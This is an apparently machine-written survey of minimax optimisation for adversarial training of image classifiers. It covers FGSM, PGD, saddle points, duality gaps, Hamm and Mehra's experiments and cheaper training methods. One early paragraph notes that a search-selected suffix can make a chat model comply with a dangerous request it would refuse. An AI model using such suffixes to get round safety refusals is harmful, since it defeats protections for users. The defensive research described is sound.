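# Efficient minimax optimisation for training neural networks against adversarial attacks

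## Robust training as a game between defender and attacker

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks harder to fool. Developers attack a network during training and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that the attacks do less damage. Mathematically, this is a game in which a defender sets the weights to minimise the network's loss and an attacker alters the inputs to maximise it. The defender therefore has to minimise a maximum, which is called minimax optimisation. For deep networks, this takes a lot of computation, and no general method is guaranteed to succeed. In *Machine vs Machine*, Hamm and Mehra (2017) trained image classifiers this way and included efficient minimax algorithms for general attacks in their list of future work.

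An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to cause an error. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted the pixel values of a photograph by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The picture looked the same to a person, but the label from GoogLeNet, an image classifier, changed from "panda" to "gibbon" (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

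Language models have a similar weakness. A chat model that refuses a dangerous request may comply if the user appends a string of seemingly meaningless characters that a search program has selected to make compliance more likely. Here the attacker chooses among discrete symbols, and the natural limit on the attack is the length of the added text.

The effect of such small changes is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n inputs, the average weight has magnitude m, and the attacker moves every input by ε in the harmful direction, the sum moves by εmn. With 100,000 inputs, an average weight magnitude of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the sum moves by 7, although no single input has changed noticeably. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so it is a poor substitute for an attack during training. Goodfellow and colleagues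 tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their undefended network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images. Training on images with random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, while training on adversarial images cut it to 17.9%.

### The training problem

Suppose the defender has N training examples. Example i consists of an input $x_i$ and its correct label $y_i$. The network $g$ has weights $u$, so $g(x_i;u)$ is its output, and the loss $\ell$ measures how far that output is from the label. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta_i$ to the input and must pick it from a set $S$ of allowed changes. The training problem is then

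$$\min_u \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\delta_i \in S} \; \ell\big(g(x_i+\delta_i;u),\,y_i\big).$$

The set $S$ is the attack class, which contains every perturbation the defender trains against. For images, it usually contains every perturbation that changes no pixel by more than ε, called the perturbation budget. This limits the max norm of the perturbation, written $\ell_\infty$, which is the largest change to any one coordinate. The maximum inside the sum, called the inner maximisation, is the search for the most damaging attack on the current weights.

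In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this formulation the basis of adversarial training. It appealed to them because it guarantees that no attack in $S$ can change the network's answer on an example if the worst-case loss on that example is small enough. The guarantee does not cover attacks outside $S$, and it requires the true maximum loss. A search that stops at a weaker attack gives only a lower bound on that loss, which makes the network look safer than it is.

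In a few simple models the inner maximisation has an exact solution. Logistic regression with weights $w$, offset $b$ and labels of +1 or −1 is one of them. Under a max-norm budget the worst perturbation shifts each input by ε against the sign of its weight (with the direction reversed for the other label), and the worst-case loss becomes

$$\log\big(1+\exp(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w^\top x+b))\big),$$

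where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The attacker has dropped out of the problem, and the defender can minimise this expression by ordinary means. Deep networks have no such formula, so the defender has to approximate the maximum by search.

The cheapest search is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once, and takes one full-sized step:

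$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(g(x;u),y)\big).$$

For logistic regression this step is exactly the worst attack. For a deep network it treats a curved loss surface as if it were flat, and it can miss badly. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(g(x^t;u),y))\big).$$

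The symbol $\Pi_{x+S}$ stands for projection, which moves any point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. With a max-norm budget, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. The name "projected gradient descent" (PGD) is slightly inaccurate, since the attacker increases the loss. Ten steps of PGD require ten gradient computations for every weight update, and these account for most of the computation in adversarial training.

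The defender's step is simpler than the attacker's. The defender replaces each input with its adversarial version and updates the weights as in normal training. If the attacker has found the true maximum, this step follows the gradient of the worst-case loss wherever that gradient exists. If not, the defender may be following the gradient of a different function, as Jiang, Chen and colleagues point out in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*.

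### Gradient descent-ascent

Training of this kind belongs to a wider family of methods. Let $f(u,v)$ be the average loss as a function of the defender's weights $u$ and of whatever the attacker controls, $v$. Gradient descent-ascent (GDA) moves $u$ down the gradient of $f$ and $v$ up it. Lee, Cho and Yun (2024), in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, compare its two versions. In simultaneous GDA both players respond to the same old position:

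$$u_{k+1} = u_k - \alpha\nabla_u f(u_k,v_k), \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k + \beta\nabla_v f(u_k,v_k).$$

In alternating GDA the defender moves and the attacker then responds to the new weights:

$$u_{k+1} = u_k - \alpha\nabla_u f(u_k,v_k), \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k + \beta\nabla_v f(u_{k+1},v_k).$$

Here α and β are the players' step sizes. If a player's variables have limits, such as a perturbation budget, a projection onto those limits follows each step. PGD training resembles alternating GDA with many attacker steps for each defender step, except that the attacker usually restarts before each one. Neither version is guaranteed to converge, even in games far simpler than neural network training, as *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) notes.

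### What counts as a solution

A solution to this game can be defined in several ways, and we need a definition before we can ask how fast a method reaches one. Suppose the defender can choose only between two classifiers, A and B, and the attacker must use one of two attacks on all inputs. The error rates are as follows.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 10% | 50% |
| Classifier B | 50% | 10% |

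If the defender commits first, the attacker sees the choice and picks the attack that causes the higher error. That error is 0.5 for either classifier, so the minimax error is 0.5. If the attacker commits first, the defender uses classifier A against attack 1 and B against attack 2, so the maximin error is 0.1. The maximin value never exceeds the minimax value, because moving second is never a disadvantage.

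A saddle point, or Nash equilibrium, is a pair of choices $(u^*,v^*)$ from which neither player gains by changing alone:

$$f(u^*,v) \le f(u^*,v^*) \le f(u,v^*) \quad \text{for all } u \text{ and } v.$$

None of the four pairs in the table qualifies. If the players start with A and attack 1, the attacker switches to attack 2, the defender then switches to B, the attacker returns to attack 1, and the defender returns to A. Hamm and Mehra saw a similar pattern in 2017 when they alternately retrained a classifier and recomputed the attack on it.

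Each player can also use a mixed strategy, which is a random choice with fixed probabilities. If the defender tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B, the expected error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3 against either attack. If the attacker chooses between the two attacks in the same way, the expected error is 0.3 for either classifier. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so these two strategies form a saddle point. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every game with finitely many choices on each side has a saddle point in mixed strategies. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) starts from this result.

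The error stays at 0.3 only if the attacker cannot see how the coin lands. The attacker may know that the defender is tossing a fair coin, but an attacker who learns which classifier is in use will pick the matching attack and raise the error back to 0.5.

The mixture's advantage also depends on the attacker having to use the same attack on every input. Suppose there are ten inputs. Under attack 1, A fails on input 1 and B fails on inputs 1 to 5. Under attack 2, A fails on inputs 6 to 10 and B fails on input 6. These numbers match the table, but an attacker who uses attack 1 on the first five inputs and attack 2 on the rest raises the mixture's error to 0.6, the same as for A or B alone.

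Mixing classifiers can help even against an attacker who chooses separately for each input. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. Half of the inputs sit at 0 on a line and have the label −1; the others sit at −1 or +1 and have the label +1. The attacker may move any input by up to 1. One simple classifier fails whenever the attacker moves a point left from 0, and another fails whenever the attacker moves it right. Both also fail on every point that the attacker moves to 0 from −1 or +1, so each classifier alone has an error of 1. With an even mixture, the attacker has to guess which way to move the points at 0 and is wrong half the time, so the error falls to 3/4. Meunier and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions on the loss, the minimax and maximin values are equal once both players may randomise.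 This result applies to distributions over classifiers, but most adversarial training produces a single network.

### Why the order of play matters

The minimax point is the right target for a single network whose weights the attacker knows. The defender publishes a model, or someone steals it, and the attacker can then study it for as long as necessary. This is a leader-follower game, with the defender as leader. Hamm and Mehra describe the minimax defence as conservative because no other choice of weights has a lower loss against an optimal attacker from the same class, and a less skilled or less informed attacker can only do less harm. The maximin point would suit a defender who sees the attack before choosing the weights, which is seldom realistic.

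The distinction hardly matters in a convex-concave game, where the loss is bowl-shaped in the defender's variables and dome-shaped in the attacker's, because the minimax and maximin values are equal under standard conditions. Deep networks give nonconvex-nonconcave games, which have neither property. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) argues that much earlier work was wrong to look for saddle points in such games. Its simplest counterexample is $f(u,v)=\sin(u+v)$. Whoever moves second can always bring the sum to the value they want, so the minimax value is 1, the maximin value is −1, and no saddle point exists, even locally. Minimax points do exist whenever the loss is continuous and both players choose from closed and bounded sets.

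A second function from the same paper, $f(u,v)=-u^2+5uv-v^2$, has a minimax point at the origin that is not a saddle point, so an algorithm that looks only for saddle points would miss it. If the defender picks $u$, the attacker's best reply is $v=5u/2$, which makes the loss $21u^2/4$, so the defender's best choice is $u=0$. But if $v$ is held at 0, the loss is $-u^2$, and the defender appears to gain by moving away from the origin. A test that ignores the attacker's reply would therefore reject the origin. Minimax points can also be hard to compute. As Jin and colleagues note, finding the global one in a nonconvex-nonconcave game is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method for all cases is known or expected.

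### Measuring the distance from a saddle point

The duality gap measures how far a pair of choices is from a saddle point. It adds what the attacker could gain by a best reply to what the defender could gain by one:

$$\mathrm{DG}(u,v) = \Big[\max_{v'} f(u,v') - f(u,v)\Big] + \Big[f(u,v) - \min_{u'} f(u',v)\Big].$$

With classifier A and attack 1, the error is 0.1. The attacker could raise it by 0.4 by switching attacks and the defender could not lower it, so the gap is 0.4. With A and attack 2, the attacker could not raise the error but the defender could lower it by 0.4, so the gap is again 0.4. If both players choose between their two options with equal probability, the gap is zero. If the defender does this while the attacker always uses attack 1, the gap is 0.2, because the defender could lower the error by that much by always using A.

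That 0.2 comes entirely from the attacker's poor play, because the defender's mixture is already the best available. Likewise, A is a minimax choice among single classifiers, but its gap is still 0.4. A positive gap therefore doesn't prove that a defence is bad. The loss under the best attack on the finished weights, $\max_{v'} f(u,v')$, is more useful to someone who wants only a robust network. *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs* (Grnarova, Levy and colleagues, 2018) reported both quantities for generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and another tries to tell them from real data.

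Neither is easy to compute. Finding the exact duality gap for such networks is NP-hard, according to *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020). Grnarova and colleagues estimated it by holding each player fixed in turn and training an opponent against it on data reserved for this purpose. Apart from sampling error, imperfect opponents can only make the estimate too small, so an estimate near zero may mean that the game is solved or that the opponents are weak.

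### Searching afresh or keeping an attacker

So far $v$ has stood for anything the attacker controls, but the computational problem depends considerably on what $v$ contains. A PGD attacker starts a new search for each input and does not keep the result. The inner maximisation therefore splits into $N$ separate problems, each with as many variables as the input has pixels. If the search is good, training approximately minimises a single function of $u$, the worst-case loss, which is nonsmooth and nonconvex. The difficulty lies in how much computation the search takes and how close it gets to the maximum.

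The alternative is an attack network, which takes an input and outputs an altered version $z(x;v)$, and which keeps its weights $v$ from one training step to the next. The problem becomes

$$\min_u \max_v \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(g(z(x_i;v);u),\,y_i\big).$$

Hamm and Mehra used an attack network with three layers of 300 hidden units, which received both the image and its correct label. Once trained, such an attacker needs only one forward pass per input and can apply what it learned from one image to others. But it can produce only the perturbations its architecture allows, so the defender trains against a smaller class of attacks. The attacker also rarely reaches its best response before the defender updates again, so the two networks keep adjusting to each other and GDA may not converge.

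Jiang and colleagues made an early comparison of training time and robustness, using a 32-layer classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A pass through the data took 107 seconds with ordinary training and 1,311 seconds with a projected gradient search for each input. With an attack network that received both the image and the loss gradient, a pass took 618 seconds. Robust accuracy (the share of test images still classified correctly under attack) was then 51.2% against a projected gradient attack, compared with 47.0% for the per-input search. Applying the attack network twice to each image took 805 seconds per pass and raised robust accuracy to 54.3%. The fastest attack network, which received the image but no gradient, took 294 seconds per pass, but the classifier trained against it had a robust accuracy of 0.01%.

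## An early minimax defence and where it failed

In a small study, Hamm and Mehra ran into most of the difficulties that later researchers have had to deal with. Hamm presented the work in *Machine Against Machine* (2017) at a workshop on machine deception, and a revised paper with Mehra followed in 2018. The figures below come from the revised paper unless stated otherwise.

Hamm and Mehra trained a small convolutional network on MNIST for 50,000 steps. Their pixel values run from −1 to 1, so a perturbation budget of 0.1 is 5% of the range from black to white. Without a defence, the network misclassified 2.6% of clean test images. The one-step FGSM attack raised the error to 44.6% at a budget of 0.1 and to 93.3% at 0.2.

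### Eighty rounds of attack and retraining

In their first experiment, Hamm and Mehra computed FGSM images against the undefended classifier (attack 1) and trained a new classifier on an equal mixture of clean and attacked images. They then computed attack 2 against the new classifier, retrained on the resulting images, and continued for 80 rounds.

At a budget of 0.1, the first retrained classifier misclassified 1.0% of images under attack 1, but 40.4% under attack 2. Retraining on attack 2 cut the error under that attack to 0.9%, while the error under attack 1 rose back to 31.1%. Each round's training mixture contained only the newest attack, and the classifier lost much of its protection against the previous one.

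Eighty rounds helped, but the classifier remained vulnerable. The last classifier had errors of 1.0% to 2.8% under attacks 1, 2 and 80, but a new attack computed against it raised the error to 11.7%. At a budget of 0.4, the new attack caused an error of only 3.1%, while attack 1, which Hamm and Mehra had computed 80 rounds earlier against a different network, caused 68.8%. Both attacks obey the same budget, so the worst-case error was at least 68.8%, and the new FGSM attack caused only a small fraction of the possible error.

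The results also varied greatly between versions of the paper. In an earlier version, which lists Hamm as the only author, the experiment at a budget of 0.3 ended with the error still alternating between about 0% after retraining and about 50% after the next attack. The new attack on the last classifier caused an error of 44.2%, compared with 4.3% in the revised paper. Both versions list the same batch size, learning rate and number of training steps, so the outcome may depend heavily on details missing from both.

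### Anticipating the attacker's next step

Retraining treats the attacked images as fixed, but the attacker will compute different images if the defender changes the weights. Hamm and Mehra built this dependence into the weight update.

Suppose the attacker takes one plain gradient step on each image:

$$z_i(u) = x_i + \eta\,\nabla_x \ell(g(x_i;u),y_i).$$

Let $f(u,Z)$ be the average loss on the attacked images $Z=(z_1,\dots,z_N)$. A change in $u$ affects this loss directly, because the network responds differently to the same images, and indirectly, because the images themselves change. The chain rule adds the two effects:

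$$\frac{df}{du} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial u} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial z_i}{\partial u}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}.$$

Ordinary adversarial training uses only the first term. To work out the second, we differentiate the attacker's step, which gives $\partial z_i/\partial u = \eta\,\partial^2\ell/\partial x_i\partial u$. Since $f$ is an average over $N$ images, $\partial f/\partial z_i$ is $1/N$ times the loss gradient for image $i$. If we also ignore the small difference between taking these derivatives at the clean image and at the attacked one, the total derivative becomes

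$$\frac{df}{du} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial u} + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial z_i\,\partial u}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i}.$$

The last term is a gradient multiplied by its own derivative, which is what we get by differentiating half the square of the gradient. The defender can therefore hold the images fixed and take an ordinary gradient step on a different function:

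$$\tilde f(u) = f(u,Z) + \frac{\eta}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|\frac{\partial \ell(g(z_i;u),y_i)}{\partial z_i}\right\|^2.$$

The added term, called the sensitivity penalty, is large when a slight change to an image would change the loss a lot. The defender therefore reduces both the current loss and what the attacker could gain from another step. Standard software can compute the update automatically, but it has to differentiate through a gradient, so each step requires more computation.

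The same derivation works for any attacker variables $v$, including the weights of an attack network. If the attacker moves up the gradient with step size σ, the defender's function is

$$f_{\text{sens}}(u) = f(u,v) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,\|\nabla_v f(u,v)\|^2.$$

In the earlier example $f(u,v)=-u^2+5uv-v^2$, the defender wrongly appears to gain by leaving the origin if $v$ stays at 0. A penalty with σ above 0.08 removes this apparent gain.

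The penalty matters because the attacker has not finished searching. At a maximum inside the allowed set, $\nabla_v f$ is zero and the indirect term disappears. A defender can therefore run a longer search or correct for a short one. Hamm and Mehra chose the correction, which resembles a single step of "unrolling", a method for generative adversarial networks in which one player's update accounts for the other's future steps.

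The experiments did not quite match the derivation. The attacker used FGSM, which keeps only the sign of each gradient component. A tiny change in the weights leaves almost all signs unchanged, so the attacked images do not change and the indirect term is zero. The penalty still discourages steep changes in the loss, a defence other researchers had already tried, but the chain rule no longer justifies the penalty for this attack.

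### Results with and without the penalty

To measure the effect of the penalty, Hamm and Mehra trained a second classifier the same way but without the penalty. This baseline is similar to the method in *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015), which had also treated robust training as a min-max problem. For both classifiers, the FGSM attack was regenerated after every weight update, whereas the 80-round procedure changed the attack only after a full retraining.

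The table gives the share of MNIST test images that each classifier got wrong. "New attack" means FGSM computed against the finished classifier, and "worst attack" means the highest error across that attack and the attacks saved from the 80 rounds.

| Training method | Test | Budget 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 rounds of retraining | New attack | 11.7% | 13.1% | 4.3% | 3.1% |
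| | Worst attack | 11.7% | 13.1% | 35.2% | 68.8% |
| Without penalty | New attack | 1.9% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 4.2% |
| | Worst attack | 4.4% | 15.7% | 13.0% | 35.5% |
| With penalty | New attack | 2.5% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| | Worst attack | 2.5% | 8.5% | 14.4% | 22.1% |

Measured by worst error, the penalty helped at three of the four budgets. At 0.1 it reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.5%, but at 0.3 the classifier without it did slightly better, with 13.0% against 14.4%. Under the new attack, which the defender was trying to anticipate, the penalty made the error slightly higher at every budget except 0.4. The table does not show how much results vary between training runs, so these small differences are weak evidence either way.

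Updating the attack more often seems to have mattered more than the penalty. At budgets of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, the classifier trained without the penalty already achieved most of the improvement compared with 80 rounds of retraining. At 0.2, however, its worst error was higher than that of the classifier from the 80 rounds.

The gap between the two tests is more worrying. With the penalty and a budget of 0.3, the attack computed against the finished classifier caused an error of 3.6%, while an old attack computed against another classifier caused 14.4%. An attacker who knows the weights should be able to do at least as well as one who copies old perturbations, so FGSM was a poor approximation to the inner maximisation, both in training and in testing.

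### A stronger attacker breaks the defence

Hamm and Mehra then trained an attack network for 30,000 steps against each finished classifier. Under this attack, the error of the classifier trained with the penalty rose to 49.8% at a budget of 0.1 and 95.6% at 0.2. At 0.3 and 0.4, it misclassified every test image. The error could exceed the 90% expected from random guessing among ten digits because the attack network also received the correct label and could alter each image to move the classifier's prediction away from it.

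Hamm and Mehra concluded that network-based attacks differ from gradient-based ones, and that a defence against one class may not work against the other. The two methods do produce different perturbations, but the attack network had to obey the same max-norm budget as FGSM, so it was finding more damaging points within the set that the defender had meant to cover. The defence failed because one gradient step had explored too little of that set.

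The penalty may even have made this harder to notice. FGSM relies on the gradient at the clean image, so a defender can defeat it by making that gradient small or misleading, without removing the harmful perturbations further away. The attack network depended less on that gradient because it was trained on the damage its finished perturbations caused.

A multi-step search such as PGD would have been the natural check, and Mądry and colleagues had used one in 2017. Hamm and Mehra cite that work but report no error rate for a multi-step attack on any of their minimax defences. Their appendix contains only a picture of digits altered by an iterated version of FGSM. The earlier version of the paper measured the iterated attack in two cases. The attack fooled the undefended classifier on every MNIST image at budgets from 0.3 to 0.6, and a classifier retrained on such images had an error of 1.0%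 or less. That error was probably measured on images computed before the retraining, because the one-step errors reported beside it were, so it is weak evidence of how the retrained classifier would handle a new attack.

A weak attack can only understate the worst-case error, so the high errors in these experiments are more reliable than the low ones. The stronger attacks now used for evaluation might have raised the low errors.

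### Minimax training against the attack network

Hamm and Mehra next trained the defender against the attack network itself. In each of 100,000 iterations, the attacker took one gradient step to raise the loss, and the defender took one step down the loss plus the penalty. For comparison, they also ran plain alternating training, which is GDA without the penalty. They tested each finished classifier with FGSM and with an attack network trained against it.

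| Budget | Penalty, attack network | Penalty, FGSM | Alternating, attack network | Alternating, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 5.8% | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 10.9% | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| 0.3 | 1.8% | 11.6% | 3.2% | 15.8% |
| 0.4 | 36.4% | 7.9% | 89.7% | 33.4% |

The two methods were close at 0.1 and 0.2, where plain alternating training had the lower worst error. The penalty was clearly better at 0.4, where its worst error was 36.4%, compared with 89.7% for plain alternating training. An error of 89.7% is about what a classifier would get by giving every image the same label.

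The penalty's advantage did not extend to budgets above 0.4. In the earlier version, at a budget of 0.4, the attack network caused an error of 55.2% in the classifier trained with the penalty and 87.3% in the one trained without it. At 0.5 and 0.6, the classifier trained with the penalty failed on every image, and the other classifier failed on about 90%.

Hamm and Mehra took the difference at 0.4 as evidence that their method reaches a minimax point and plain alternating training reaches a local saddle point. They also ran the algorithm with the players' roles exchanged, to look for a maximin point. Of the three methods, the minimax run settled at the highest error level and the maximin run at the lowest, which fits the theory. But the different results could also come from different step sizes or incomplete training. The derivation sets the penalty weight equal to the attacker's step size,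 whereas the experiments fixed the weight at 1, and the appendix gives a learning rate of 0.001 for the attack network. Hamm and Mehra note that, for deep networks, their methods can find only local solutions.

The classifiers trained with the penalty against the attack network were also fairly robust to FGSM, which was not used in their training, with error between 5.8% and 11.6%. Since classifiers trained against FGSM had failed badly against the attack network, Hamm and Mehra suggested that the attacks the network can produce include some of the gradient-based ones. Results on their second dataset did not support this.

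### Weaker results on colour photographs

Hamm and Mehra repeated the experiments on CIFAR-10 and reported them in the appendix. Their undefended classifier misclassified 22.2% of clean images. They also rescaled each picture by the spread of its pixel values, so a budget of 0.05 means a tenth of that picture's standard deviation and can't be directly converted to the usual CIFAR-10 budgets.

| Training method | FGSM, budget 0.05 | Attack network, 0.05 | FGSM, 0.08 | Attack network, 0.08 |
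|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.6% | 50.4% | 82.3% | 68.5% |
| Against FGSM, with penalty | 48.1% | 34.3% | 46.2% | 60.7% |
| Against attack network, with penalty | 73.1% | 23.9% | 77.5% | 26.6% |
| Against attack network, alternating | 72.1% | 23.8% | 77.1% | 25.8% |

Training against the attack network reduced the error under that attack almost to the level for clean images. But the same classifiers were nearly as vulnerable to FGSM as the undefended one. The penalty made no useful difference here, and plain alternating training was very slightly better at both budgets in the table.

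The attack network was also weaker than FGSM against the undefended classifier, although it had been stronger on MNIST at a budget of 0.1. Its architecture may be part of the reason. It had the same three layers of 300 units as on MNIST, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values compared with 784 for an MNIST image, so layers of the same width had to carry much more information.

Results for the defences against FGSM were also mixed. Under a new FGSM attack with a budget of 0.05, the classifier trained without the penalty had an error of 45.6%, compared with 48.1% for the one trained with it. At 0.08, the penalised classifier did better, with an error of 46.2% compared with 48.5%. A classifier given forty rounds of simple retraining had an error of 33.8% under FGSM at 0.08, but 79.7% under the attack network. The penalised classifier's error under the attack network was 60.7%. Judged by the worse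 of these two attacks, the penalised classifier was more robust than the retrained one, but it still failed on most images.

### The problem Hamm and Mehra left open

Hamm and Mehra described the choice of attack class as a seemingly inevitable trade-off. A large class is difficult for the defender to model and to search for its worst attack, but the worst attack in a small class does not represent what a real attacker could do, so the resulting defence fails against attacks from outside the class. Their experiments used two small classes, a single gradient step and the output of one modest network, and both led to such failures.

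They proposed training against several classes at once. Some of the attacks would be fixed procedures, such as FGSM and its iterated version, and others would be attack networks with different architectures. Number the attacks from 1 to $M$, and let $L_j(u)$ be the average loss that attack $j$ causes when the defender's weights are $u$. For an attack network, $L_j(u)$ is the highest loss that any setting of the network's own weights can cause. The defender would then solve

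$$\min_u \; \max_{1\le j\le M} \; L_j(u).$$

The maximum over $j$ selects whichever attack is currently strongest, and each attack network needs a further maximisation over its own weights. When the defender's weights change, the best settings for every attack network also change, and a different attack may become the strongest. In their tests, Hamm and Mehra trained an attack network for 30,000 steps. If the defender took 100,000 steps and an attack network were retrained that thoroughly after each one, that network alone would need 3 billion training steps. They did not attempt the calculation because it required too much computation. Later researchers found ways to combine several kinds of attack with less computation, but these do not solve the formula in general.

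The paper ends with plans for future work, including efficient minimax algorithms for general attacks and a study of how well a defence works against attacks outside the class it was trained on. These two aims are connected, because a faster solver would let the defender train against a larger class, leaving fewer attacks outside it.

Vincent, Berard and colleagues later took up part of this programme in *Adversarial Example Games*, which studies a game between an attack generator and a classifier from a given family. They proved that the game has an equilibrium, and that the best generator can produce attacks that work against any classifier in the family. They used the game mainly to build stronger attacks rather than to train a defence.

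Hamm's companion paper on the solver, *K-Beam Minimax* (2018), addressed the risk that the attacker settles on a poor local maximum. The algorithm keeps K candidate solutions for the attacker instead of one, and its running time grows more slowly than K. The analysis allows the attacker's problem to have many local maxima, but it assumes that the loss is convex in the defender's variables, which is not true of a deep network. The experiments covered toy surfaces, generative adversarial networks and the transfer of classifiers between datasets, but not defences against adversarial examples.

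## Making the attacker's step cheap and accurate

Hamm and Mehra's defences against FGSM failed because one gradient step missed much of the damage that an attacker could do within the same perturbation budget. A longer search finds more of it, but each search step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. Researchers have therefore tried to get the effect of a long search with less computation, and they disagree about how good the search has to be.

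### Counting the cost

A forward pass runs a batch of inputs through the network to compute the loss, and a backward pass works back through the layers to compute the gradient. Ordinary training needs one of each per weight update. A PGD attack with K steps adds K more pairs, because each step needs a new gradient with respect to the input. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, therefore estimate that training with this attack takes roughly K+1 times as much computation as ordinary training.

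CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. With batches of 128, one run through the data (an epoch) takes 391 weight updates, and 100 epochs take 39,100. Ordinary training needs one pair of forward and backward passes per update, or 39,100 pairs in total. Adversarial training with K = 10 needs 430,100 pairs, and the attacker accounts for 391,000 of them.

Measured training times are somewhat higher than this count implies. *You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that a 34-layer classifier took 233 minutes to train without attacks, 1,134 minutes with three attack steps, 1,574 with five and 2,713 with ten. The first three steps added about 300 minutes each, and each later step added 220 to 228 minutes, nearly as long as training without attacks. Robust accuracy was 39.2% with three steps, 43.9% with five and 47.0% with ten, so the gain per step fell sharply after the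 fifth.

### When the defender can hold the attack fixed

PGD training updates the weights as if the attacked images were fixed, which leaves out the second term of the chain rule in the previous section. Danskin's theorem, published in 1967, gives conditions under which the gradient is still correct without that term.

Let $L(u,\delta)$ be the loss on one example, and let $\varphi(u)=\max_{\delta\in S}L(u,\delta)$ be its worst-case value. Let $S^*(u)$ contain every perturbation that reaches this maximum. Suppose that $S$ is closed and bounded, and that $L$ and its gradient with respect to $u$ are continuous in both variables. If the weights move in direction $d$, the worst-case loss then changes at the rate

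$$\varphi'(u;d)=\max_{\delta\in S^*(u)}\nabla_u L(u,\delta)\cdot d.$$

If there is only one worst perturbation $\delta^*$, then $\varphi$ has an ordinary gradient, $\nabla_u L(u,\delta^*)$. The defender can solve the inner problem by any method, hold $\delta^*$ fixed and take a descent step using this gradient, without differentiating through the search.

Deep networks often break these conditions because many use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and so put kinks in the loss. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of the theorem that allows kinks but still needs at least one exact maximiser. If the search stops at a weaker attack, the gradient there can be zero, which stalls training even though the worst-case loss could still fall. PGD gives no proof that it has found the maximum, so the theorem does not strictly apply to PGD training.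 *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges this but notes that the method works well in practice.

A different problem arises when several attacks tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues had stated, as a corollary of the theorem, that the negative gradient at any one of these worst attacks, unless it is zero, is a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre et al., 2023) gave a counterexample in which the loss rises instead, whatever the learning rate. The corollary uses only one worst attack, whereas the formula above takes the maximum over all of them.

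A network with two weights is enough to see how this happens. Suppose the attacker has two perturbations, $a$ and $b$, with losses

$$L_a(u)=1+2u_1+u_2,\qquad L_b(u)=1-2u_1+u_2.$$

At $u=(0,0)$ both losses are 1. The gradient under $a$ is (2, 1), so a step of size α against it takes the weights to (−2α, −α). The loss under $a$ falls to 1 − 5α, but the loss under $b$ rises to 1 + 3α. The attacker switches to $b$, and the defender is worse off for every positive α. Lowering $u_2$ alone would have reduced both losses.

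The remedy from Latorre and colleagues, Danskin's Descent Direction, uses several attacks at once. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains in an appendix on language processing that the defender computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights for each attack, then looks for the best weighted average of these gradients. The shortest average gives the steepest descent. In the example, averaging the two gradients equally gives (0, 1), and a step in the opposite direction lowers both losses.

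If the defender runs M separate searches of K steps, it needs about M(K+1) pairs of passes, or 55 for five searches of ten steps. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that robustness rose faster early in training than with PGD, and training was more stable. But PGD training did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using statistics from the batch. Many standard image classifiers have both. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain this, so although the corollary is wrong, it is still unclear how much the error matters in practice.

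### Reusing gradients and shortening the search

One backward pass can compute the gradients for both the weights and the images. Shafahi and colleagues' "free" adversarial training uses that pass to update the defender's weights and the attacker's perturbation together, which is simultaneous GDA. Since each pass gives the attacker only one step, the trainer repeats every batch m times in a row and divides the number of epochs by m, which keeps the total computation close to that of ordinary training.

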